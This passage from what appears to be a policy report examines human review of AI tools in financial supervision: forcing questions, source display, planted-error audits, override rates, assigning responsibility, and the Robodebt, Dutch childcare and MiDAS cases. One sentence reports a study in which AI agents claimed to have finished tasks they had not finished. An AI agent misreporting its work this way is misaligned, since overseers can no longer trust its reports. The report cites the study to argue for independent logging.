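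But *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these designs also made people less likely to accept correct suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing measures on a task closer to supervision, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and reports that the measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

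AI agents often show a plan before they act, and an authority might want reviewers to answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

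The "what if" group accepted faulty work most often and the assumptions group least often, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. The results for overall accuracy are harder to interpret, because the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures but did worse than the group with no questions after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, so an authority should not choose prompts based on which ones staff like. On this evidence, it should test a prompt on its own reviewers before making it compulsory.

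### Showing the evidence beside each claim

An explanation from the tool can make its answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a language model's answers. Adding an explanation made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Adding clickable sources made them less likely to rely on wrong answers and somewhat more likely to rely on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

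Sources help only if people look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, although relevant ones increased it more. Participants checked the citations for just under 10% of the answers that had any, although checking only required moving the mouse over a number. They may have had less reason to check than the people in the other experiment, who were trying to answer correctly.

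Many reviewers may not make even the single click that Machado has in mind, so the tool could print the relevant passage next to each claim. If the draft says the firm left alerts unread for six weeks, the official would see the lines of the alert log beside that sentence. Some evidence supports making checks this easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking them took less effort than doing the task.

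A short passage can mislead if the next sentence changes its meaning, so the official still needs the whole document. She also cannot find an omission by checking the draft's claims, since they may all be correctly sourced even if the draft never mentions the compliance officer's illness. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that nothing in an output points to a missing fact, and that finding one requires redoing the work.

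Adding more AI reviewers may not solve this. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would probably also increase as an authority added systems.

For serious measures, the official should therefore read the firm's reply before reading the draft and list the points that need an answer. This takes longer than checking sources, but it lets her compare the draft with her list.

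### Showing uncertainty

If a tool marks its least certain claims, a reviewer can focus on those. The evidence that this works is mixed. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier research and report that only some ways of showing a language model's uncertainty help people decide when to rely on it.

The marks also need to be accurate. About 80% of the claims the tool rates as 80% certain should be correct, and the authority can check this on cases with known answers. Even with accurate marks, a reviewer may skim everything the tool has left unmarked, including mistakes it rated as highly certain.

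Telling reviewers only the tool's average error rate could lead them to check nothing when that rate is low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine figures. It was told that looking up a figure took three minutes and that missing an error would lose ten hours. Checking all nine figures therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer nearly always checked either all the figures or none, and it switched from none to all at about that rate.

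People may behave differently. But an official who hears that a tool is right 98% of the time could reasonably reach the same conclusion and stop checking, and she would then miss all the remaining errors. She also needs to know how many hours of work a missed error causes. If it caused 100 hours instead of ten, checking every figure would be worthwhile at an error rate above 0.45%.

### Asking for reasons both ways

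Many systems let a reviewer accept an output with one click but ask for an explanation if she rejects it, which makes accepting easier whatever the file contains. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured a similar effect with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

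The people with this extra work rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An authority might accept that trade-off for spelling corrections, but it should not do so where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

The simplest remedy is to ask for reasons in both cases. Beck and colleagues did not test this, but the argument for it is that both choices would then require similar effort. The request should be specific, because a reviewer can write "I agree with the analysis" without thinking. The official in the payments case could name the document that best supports the restriction and the strongest point against it. At two minutes per file, this would take about 33 hours for 1,000 files, which is a good reason not to require it for routine reminders. Reviewers may also start pasting in standard sentences or having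 a chatbot write them, so someone should read a sample.

Paying for accuracy is not an obvious substitute. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, but the offer made no meaningful difference. However, the bonus was small, and people who already find a task hard may be unable to put in much more effort.

### A second reviewer for severe measures

Before the authority withdraws a licence, it can ask a second official to review the case. If each official catches 40% of errors, independently of the other, together they will catch 64%. The second official adds much less if both tend to miss the same errors.

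A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two formal overseers, they identified a risk that each would leave responsibility to the other. If both officials relaxed and each caught only 25% of errors, two independent reviews would together catch about 44%, barely more than one careful review would catch, and would take twice the work.

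The authority can reduce this risk by withholding the first official's conclusion from the second until the second has recorded her own. Both should check the facts on which the measure depends. If one checks only the facts and the other only the legal wording, only one official can catch each error. Two independent checks double the cost of review, so they make sense for licence withdrawals and large fines but not for ordinary information requests.

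### Keeping the ability to check

A reviewer who never does the original work may lose the skill she needs to judge it, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done. Machado says the ECB is responding with targeted training, safe environments for experimenting with AI and a culture of mutual challenge. These should help staff use the tools well, but it is less clear that they will help staff keep the ability to work without the tools.

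To be able to judge files without the tool, officials need regular practice on real files with it switched off. If an official handles 200 files a year and does one in ten unaided, and each of those takes two hours longer, the practice takes 40 extra hours a year. It also shows the authority how well she performs alone, which it needs to know anyway to judge whether the tool helps. New staff should do a larger share of their files this way, since they are still learning.

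Rotation serves a related purpose, since people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note. Reviewers could spend part of the year inspecting firms or drafting findings themselves, which would also show them what documents leave out. However, a newly arrived reviewer knows less about the firms in her queue. Nobody has established how much practice or rotation is enough for supervisors, so an authority will have to monitor whether their unaided performance declines.

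### Planting errors to see what reviewers catch

An authority can plant mistakes to test whether its reviewers notice them. Staff outside the review team take closed cases with known answers, alter some of the tool's outputs and mix the cases into the normal queue. They keep a list of the altered files, and the system stops those files from reaching a firm. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when, and the authority should use the results to improve the process before it considers judging individuals.

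Suppose staff plant 50 errors among 1,000 files and reviewers catch 20, or 40%. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50), or about seven percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. If the tool then makes errors in 40 of another 1,000 files, reviewers would catch 16 and miss 24 at the measured rate. Across the 95% interval, they could miss anywhere from about 18 to 30.

This calculation assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants corrected misspelled figures 82% of the time but caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems generally found blatant planted errors more often than subtle ones. A test made up of obvious mistakes would make an authority's review look more effective than it is.

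The overall rate of 40% could hide a pattern like this one, with invented figures:

| Kind of planted error | Planted | Caught | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure copied from a document | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Rule applied to the wrong kind of firm | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Important fact left out | 20 | 4 | 20% |

If 30 of the tool's 40 real errors were omissions and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, reviewers would catch about 11 and miss 29. The authority should plant errors, including omissions, in the proportions the tool makes them, as far as it knows. With so few errors of each kind, the separate rates are rough, but they can still show where reviewers need help.

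Planting errors would also raise the share of files in which reviewers find mistakes from the usual 4% to about 9%, which may make the reviewers more alert. Spreading the 50 errors over several months would make the test more realistic but delay the result.

If reviewers are supposed to check files that the tool has cleared, some of the planted errors should be in those files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food aid payments, shows the benefit of checking them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 24 met it if ordinary review also continued.

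### Reading override rates

Most systems record how often reviewers override them, so managers are likely to see this figure first. As with the acceptance rate, they can learn little from it alone. In the table below, three invented teams each review 1,000 outputs and override 30 of them (3%).

| Wrong outputs from the tool | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed to wrong | Wrong results after review |
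|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 14 |
| 40 | 16 | 14 | 38 |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

The first team has a good tool and catches nearly all of the tool's mistakes, while the third has a poor tool and lets most of that tool's mistakes through.

RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, has a similarly ambiguous record. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagreed with it 3.2% of the time, and 18% of the people it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. Officials may have been inattentive, but these figures do not show how many ratings they should have changed. The 3.2% covers all ratings, including the low ones, and a high-risk rating can be reasonable even if most of the people who receive it never reoffend, because their risk may still be well above average.

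A higher override rate is not necessarily better. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors working with AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The assisted doctors must therefore often have passed over a correct answer. If an authority set a minimum override rate to show that its reviewers were paying attention, they could meet it by changing correct outputs.

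The authority therefore also needs to know the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept, which Beck and colleagues call undercorrection, and the share of right outputs that reviewers reject, or overcorrection. For the second team in the table, undercorrection is 60% and overcorrection is about 1.5%. To calculate these rates, the authority needs cases where the correct answer is later established, for example by an inspection, an audit or a successful appeal.

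Such cases are not a fair sample, because a firm with an accepted low risk score may never get a visit. Senior colleagues should therefore also decide a random selection of cases again, without seeing the earlier answers. They could re-examine all 30 of the second team's overrides in a few days and find the 14 that were mistaken. Errors among the accepted outputs are harder to find, because only 24 of the 970 are wrong, and a random sample of 100 would contain two or three. Planting errors is the more practical way to estimate how many wrong outputs reviewers miss.

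## Assigning responsibility to named people

Even a careful review lets some of a tool's errors through, so an authority has to decide in advance who answers for them. Suppose its AI tool flags a bank because the bank's commercial property loans have grown by 40% in a year. A case supervisor reads the tool's summary and proposes a restriction, and the authority's board forbids the bank to make new property loans until it improves its controls. The bank then shows that it had made hardly any new loans. It had bought a portfolio of loans from a competitor. Its annual report explains this on page 61, but the tool's summary left it out.

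A vendor supplied the language model, and the authority's data team set the score above which the tool flags a bank. The supervisor relied on the summary, and the board adopted the restriction. Each could plausibly say that someone else was responsible, because "responsible" can mean several things.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Legal authority is the power to make a decision that binds the bank. A task duty is an obligation to do a piece of work properly, such as testing the threshold. Answerability is the obligation to explain and justify a result to someone entitled to ask. Liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation.

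| | Legal authority over the bank | Task | Answers to | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | None | Supply the model that the contract describes | The authority | Mostly what the contract provides |
| Data team | None | Test and set the threshold | Its managers | Usually no more than workplace discipline |
| Case supervisor | None, unless the law allows delegation to her | Check the facts and propose a measure | Her managers and the board | Usually no more than workplace discipline |
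| Board | Adopts the restriction | Consider the proposal and the bank's reply | The bank, the courts and the legislature | Usually falls on the authority as a body, if on anyone |

The board has all the legal authority but knows the least about the tool. The data team has no power over any bank, but it set the threshold that determined which banks a supervisor looked at. The team may have set it well, since even a sensible threshold produces some wrong flags.

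Having to answer for a result is also different from deserving blame for it. Baum and colleagues explain that a person who owes an answer can offer a justification, denying that she did anything wrong, or an excuse, admitting the mistake but showing that blaming her would be unfair. She is open to blame only if she has neither. The board owes the bank an explanation of the restriction even if nobody told the board about the purchased loans. Whether its ignorance is an excuse depends partly on whether it asked how staff had checked the growth figure.

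### Whether AI can leave nobody responsible

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this stops being fair once machines learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. Unless society gave up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, it would face a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible.

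The property loans seem to fit his description. The vendor's engineers knew nothing about this bank, and the data team could not have predicted that the model would drop this particular fact. The supervisor saw a fluent summary with no sign of an omission, and the board saw a short paper based on it.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) rejects this conclusion. It discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. On this view, the commander had control and can deserve blame because he could have chosen not to activate the weapon. The same reasoning would apply to the official who put the screening tool into service.

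This reply addresses control better than knowledge. Someone who chooses to start a system controls whether it runs, but blame for a particular harm usually also requires that they could have foreseen it. An authority can meet this condition without predicting individual errors. If it has tested the tool, it knows roughly how many summaries in a hundred omit something important. An official who puts the tool into service with that knowledge has foreseen this kind of harm and judged it acceptable.

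If the authority never ran the tests, someone is at fault for that. A gap in blame remains only for failures that no reasonable test would have revealed. Baum and colleagues argue that even then, the person directing an AI agent owes an account of what happened, because she could have taken precautions earlier. They expect AI agents to leave too many people answerable rather than too few. The person who directs an agent and the company that provides it can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

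Their account covers one person directing one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it applies to several people who share oversight, or to an institution, and a supervisory authority involves both. When many people in an organisation are answerable, it can look from outside as if nobody is responsible. For example, if the bank's lawyer writes to the authority, four departments might each refer her to another, leaving her without an answer.

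When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) adds a "problem of many things", because a modern system also combines many technologies, which makes the responsible person harder to find.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the gap cannot be closed and "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can cope. For supervision, the deflationists are largely right about answerability, because the law already requires the authority to give the bank its reasons. They are less convincing about blame, because an institution can easily blame the wrong person.

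### Blame for the nearest person, or for the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases was the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency, after automation had given them little practice at flying by hand.

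The case supervisor is in a similar position. Her name is on the proposal, and in hindsight she could have read page 61. Investigators who start from her signature may never consider how many files she had that week, or whether anyone had told her that the tool omits facts.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes the opposite concern, that AI becomes a "responsibility shield" and draws blame away from people who deserve it. Managers might justify the restriction by telling the bank only that the system had flagged it. Their legal responsibility cannot pass to the software because, as Mills notes, AI systems have no legal personality and nobody can sue or prosecute them.

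Blaming either the supervisor or the software draws attention away from the officials who bought the tool, set its threshold, accepted its error rate and decided how much time supervisors would have. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a choice between holding designers responsible, because they should have foreseen the harm, and holding users responsible, because they chose to rely on the algorithm. In a supervisory authority, however, someone other than the user often makes the choice to rely on the tool.

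An authority can reduce both dangers by blaming people only for choices they had the information and power to make differently. To apply that rule, it has to know who made each choice.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Philosophers have also tried to specify in advance what it takes for people to remain responsible for an autonomous system. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. It develops them mainly for weapons but also discusses other systems, such as self-driving cars.

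The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. One example of a system that fails this condition is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf pictures it was trained on had snow in the background, so it had learned to detect snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

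A supervisory tool could learn that troubled banks file their returns late, and then flag banks for filing late. Changing only the filing date and rerunning the tool would reveal this.

A language model can take account of the difference between making loans and buying them, but only if it picks out the relevant fact. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and others, in which language models handled neatly presented ethical problems well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features when other material surrounded them. A bank's file, where the crucial fact may be on page 61, is closer to the second kind of problem. Newer models may do better, but the authority would have to test that on its own files.

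A system can also respond well in each case but badly overall. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. There is a good reason for every meeting it declines, but by the end of the week it has mostly turned away students who needed supervision. Each flag from a screening tool might likewise be defensible, yet together the flags might direct nearly all the inspectors to small banks. To test for tracking, the authority therefore has to look at patterns over many cases as well as single files.

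The condition also does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven allow a system to follow the reasons of its designers or of legislators, not only those of its user. This can be a problem for a supervisor. For example, a vendor might train its model to avoid accusing named people. That is sensible in a public chatbot, but it might also make the model soften a finding about a dishonest bank manager.

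The tracing condition requires every outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Baum and colleagues specify that the person to whom an outcome is traced must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for what it does.

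The condition concerns what the system can do and what effects it may have. It does not require understanding how a model produces each output, which nobody can do for today's language models. The FSB gives the example of an insurer using a model whose vendor admits that it does not fully understand how the model arrives at its answers. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug based on clinical trials even if nobody knows exactly how it works. Similarly, an official who knows how often a tool omits important facts, and from which documents, can take responsibility for a defined use of it.

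The way authorities divide work makes it more likely that no single person has both enough knowledge of a tool and enough power to refuse it. For example, the analyst who tested the tool may understand it but be unable to refuse to use it, while the board member who could refuse has never seen the test results. The authority could brief a senior official until she can explain the tool's main errors in her own words. It could also give the analyst the power to suspend the tool.

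With current models, an authority can probably meet both conditions for a narrow, tested task, such as summarising annual reports. It will find this much harder with an agent that chooses its own steps, because testing the final output may not reveal problems in the steps the agent took.

### A responsibility table for one restriction

The table below assigns the choices behind the property-loan restriction. In use, each row would carry a person's name and a deputy's.

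| Choice | Role | Information needed | Power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the model | Head of technology | The model's known limits and the vendor's policy on changes | Reject the vendor or demand better terms | The contract and the reasons for choosing this vendor |
| Accept the error rate | Director of bank supervision | Tests on similar banks, covering wrong flags, missed problems and omitted facts | Approve, limit or refuse the use | A signed acceptance with the rates, version, permitted use and expiry date |
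| Set the threshold | Head of supervisory planning, advised by the data team | Banks flagged and problems missed at each setting, and the staff available | Raise or lower it | The options considered and the reason for the choice |
| Keep the tool within its tested limits | A tool owner who did not build it | Notices of changes, new test results and errors that supervisors report | Suspend the tool without asking permission | A log of versions, tests and suspensions |
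| Pursue the flag | Case supervisor | The passages behind the flag and the bank's full documents | Dismiss the flag or investigate | Her own view and the documents she read |
| Propose the restriction | Head of the bank's supervisory team | Verified facts, the bank's reply and milder measures | Send the case back or propose something else | A proposal with a source for each fact and any disagreement among staff |
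| Adopt the restriction | Board | The proposal, the bank's reply and the part the tool played | Adopt, soften or refuse it | The reasons and the vote |
| Review the restriction | Head of the bank's supervisory team | The bank's progress and any new evidence | Propose lifting or changing it | A dated review |

With these records, the authority can find out why the purchased loans went unnoticed. If the director had accepted the tool on condition that supervisors read the annual report before pursuing a flag, and the case supervisor had time to read it but did not, the failure was mainly the case supervisor's. If nobody had tested the tool for omitted facts, the director should not have approved it for summaries. If omissions became more common after the vendor changed the model, responsibility depends on whether the vendor had told the tool owner. The board has to answer to the bank in all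 three cases.

Senior staff should not be able to use the table to pass responsibility down. If a team head gives a supervisor forty flags and one day to check them, the authority should record that as the team head's decision. A signature in a row does not prove that the signer had the information in that row, so the record should also include what the signer received.

### The person who accepted the error rate

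Authorities probably find this row the easiest to leave empty. The data team reports that the tool performs well, the project board notes the report, and supervisors start using the tool without anyone having decided that its remaining errors are acceptable.

Suppose the tool writes 300 summaries a year and tests show that 4% of them, or 12, omit an important fact. If supervisors who read the source documents notice three-quarters of the omissions, about three a year will go unnoticed. A director who signs for the tool knowing these figures accepts those three omissions and cannot later call one of them unforeseeable.

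She may still have a good answer, because without the tool supervisors might have had time to study only half as many banks and might have overlooked more serious problems. Her signature also protects the case supervisor, because it shows that the authority expected some errors to get past a competent reader.

The acceptance needs a limit, or it will still apply if the tool gets worse. At the tested rate, supervisors should notice about nine omissions a year, or two a quarter. Nine in one quarter would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The tool may have got worse, or supervisors may have become better at spotting omissions, and the tool owner should suspend it for this task until she knows which.

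The director should decide whether to accept the tool herself, rather than leave that decision to the people who built it. They can measure how often it fails, but she has to judge how much harm those failures would do to banks and depositors. The FSB similarly advises financial institutions to have a tool monitored after launch by staff who did not help design it.

### Records of what the software and the people did

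*AUDITA* (2026), which proposes an auditing method for systems of AI agents, argues that accountability requires evidence of what a system did. Rules that make organisations log events do not determine what a log must contain for anyone to assign responsibility from it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. It calls for an auditable chain from the source data to the effects of an action, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. In the property-loan case, the prediction was a risk score, the recommendation was to investigate, the decision was the board's, and the execution was the letter to the bank. A log that contained only "restriction approved" would omit the prediction, the recommendation and the execution.

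For generative AI and agents, the FSB suggests also keeping the version of the instructions given to the model, the model's settings, and the data and tools an agent used. It lists the model's written reasoning as a useful record, although this may not match how the model reached its answer. Baum and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing a task when the system they were working on showed that they had not. An authority should therefore record an agent's actions from the systems the agent used. If the agent says it read the annual report, the document store should show that it opened the file.

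An authority can test its records by asking someone who had no part in a closed case to establish from them which version of the tool ran, which documents it received, what the supervisor read and what the board knew. If that person cannot do so in a day or two, the authority will have trouble explaining the case to a court three years later. The authority should run this test while the people involved in the case still work there and can point out what is missing.

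### What a vendor can and cannot take on

Much of the information in the table comes from the vendor. Large banks told the FSB that they often have little insight into a vendor's training data or model. Some ask vendors for standard disclosures, require notice of changes, and read release notes to check whether an update has added AI features that nobody approved. A supervisor faces the same risk with ordinary office software. If an update adds a button that summarises documents, staff may start using it on bank files before anyone has accepted its error rate.

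Where a vendor will not provide enough information, the FSB suggests more testing, closer oversight or restricting the product to less important work. It adds that an institution may decide not to use the product. Warranties and indemnities, which are contractual promises about quality and compensation, might cover some of the authority's losses. But they cannot transfer its duty to give the bank reasons, so they are no substitute for information about the tool.

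A vendor may also withdraw a model while a dispute about its output continues. The authority should keep the exact inputs and outputs for every case that leads to a serious measure. If it uses an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own computers, it can keep a copy of the model and repeat the analysis. This may justify a slightly less capable model for work that courts are likely to examine.

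### Whether authorities meet the standard they set for firms

The UK's Senior Managers Regime already requires financial firms to assign each important area of their business to a named senior manager whom the FCA has approved. A formal statement sets out what the manager is responsible for, and she must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in her area.

None of the firms that responded to Mills's review wanted to change this model. He expects it to keep working well while AI assists people or makes recommendations. It becomes harder to apply when a person approves actions that AI has prepared, and harder still when she only monitors the results, because she may struggle to show that she had meaningful control. Mills therefore wants clearer guidance on what reasonable steps involve. For an official who accepts a tool's error rate, those steps would surely include reading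 the test results, setting limits on the tool's use and checking that someone enforces them.

The FSB's practices for financial institutions are more detailed about AI and include clear roles, an inventory of AI uses that records who is accountable, and a responsibility matrix showing who oversees a tool at each stage of its life. Risk management, testing and audit should be independent of the developers. Institutions should investigate when reviewers always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. The FSB says institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

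Mills writes that the FCA holds its own AI to the same expectations it places on firms, including explainability, auditability and human oversight. These expectations do not by themselves make a named official responsible for each tool. The FCA and the Bank of England voluntarily publish statements of their senior officials' responsibilities modelled on the Senior Managers Regime, but without the fines and bans that help enforce the regime in firms.

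Figures from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which Resch quotes, suggest that many authorities have done much less. Some 37% had no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision. Only 3% had developed one specifically for their supervisory tools, 6% had regular ethical audits, and 5% published reports on how AI affected their supervisory decisions. By contrast, according to Resch, the FCA requires an independent evaluation of every AI use before deployment.

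These figures show that many authorities could not produce the documents the FSB recommends that banks keep. They include no comparable survey of firms, so they do not show that authorities are behind the firms they supervise.

Authorities have reasons not to copy the firms' regime in full. An official who risked a personal fine whenever a bank failed might restrict healthy banks to protect herself, while fear of being sued by banks might make her hesitate to restrict any. Boards also take many supervisory decisions collectively, partly so that a bank cannot put pressure on one person. These are arguments against personal penalties for honest mistakes, not against assigning responsibility for the choices behind an authority's tools. An authority can still adopt written responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps, and have an audit office or a parliamentary committee examine whether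 officials took those steps. Where publishing a name would expose an official to pressure from banks, the authority can publish the role and give the name to the auditors.

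## Detecting failure and putting it right

The people accountable for a tool can suspend it only if they find out that it is failing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud are well-known cases of harmful automated enforcement. In each, warnings reached the government long before the harm was stopped or repaired. The cases had different causes, so the same safeguard would not have prevented all three.

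### An unlawful calculation in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to look for benefit overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to supply evidence or face a debt.

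In a hypothetical case, a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then correctly reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Her earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented rates), the system would calculate from that average an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight. She would receive a demand for A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

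In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court declared such debts invalid where the government had no evidence of the person's fortnightly income other than averaged tax data. He put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives higher counts of 794,000 debts and 526,000 people.

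IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summed up the official inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether a human in the loop helps depends on what that person does. An official told to check the woman's file against the averaging rule would have divided A$26,000 by 26, got the same answer as the system and approved the demand. To help her, the official would have had to ask for payslips or reject the rule.

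Carney describes Robodebt as little more than an older data-matching process with the human investigation removed. Officials had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, whereas the system raised 20,000 a week. Investigating each case as before would have taken about 52 times as much work, so the scheme could not have checked cases properly at that scale. Clarke's case study distinguishes between poor data matching, faulty inference and inadequate legal foundations. Testing might have exposed the first two faults, but identifying the third required a lawyer.

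### Warnings that changed nothing

Some people challenged their debts before a tribunal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaging had produced an accurate debt, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The government therefore lost about 79% of these cases. Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that averaging was unlawful in March 2017 and four more times that year.

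The government did not appeal against these rulings. It corrected the individual debts and went on using the same calculation for everyone else. First-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, whereas an appeal would have made the issue public. Carney, citing the inquiry, says the government avoided appeals deliberately, because a loss at the next level would have threatened the whole scheme. He also estimates that only one debt in 2,000 reached an external tribunal, so most people gained nothing from the rulings.

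Other warnings came from inside the government. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director who raised concerns in 2014 about the lack of testing, and staff who felt silenced. In August 2018, outside lawyers gave the social services department draft advice that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

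Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but left doubts about its legality out of the published report, according to Carney. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and another had misled colleagues in 2015 while the proposal was being prepared for Cabinet. The Commission cleared four others of corrupt conduct and referred nobody for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

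Justice Murphy saw little evidence in 2021 that ministers or senior officials had known the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview on the website of APRA, Australia's bank supervisor, quotes the Royal Commission's finding two years later of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. An authority should therefore be slow to close a matter permanently after the first investigation.

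### Dutch officials who saw a flag without a reason

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits and sent the riskiest to officials for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They could examine a parent's documents but could not tell whether the score came from a suspicious payment or from the parent's nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used nationality as a risk indicator.

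An official who is not told why a case was flagged can only search the file for something wrong. Many parents had missed a payment or lacked a document, and the tax authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit because of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Showing officials the reason for each flag would have helped them spot discrimination, but parents with small errors would still have faced ruinous repayment demands. The tax authority also found many of the families by investigating whole childcare agencies, so the model caused only part of the harm.

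In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's harshness, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate a group of parents, but it did not follow that advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for a decision on further losses.

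### Michigan's error rates with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to make fraud findings from October 2013 until 2015. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records, and sometimes spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks in that quarter, much as Robodebt did. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. Claimants who did not reply in time could be found by default to have committed fraud, with a penalty of four times the disputed benefits.

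The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. In about 22,000 cases the system had decided alone, 93% of the findings were wrong. In about 31,000 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. In total, roughly 34,000 findings were wrong.

The cases staff handled may have differed from the rest, so the lower rate does not show that staff prevented half of the mistakes. "Some human involvement" may also have meant very little. But an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud. An agency that required only that a person take part would have counted all 31,000 of these cases as properly handled. Officials needed evidence that the claimant had intended to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire did not provide it.

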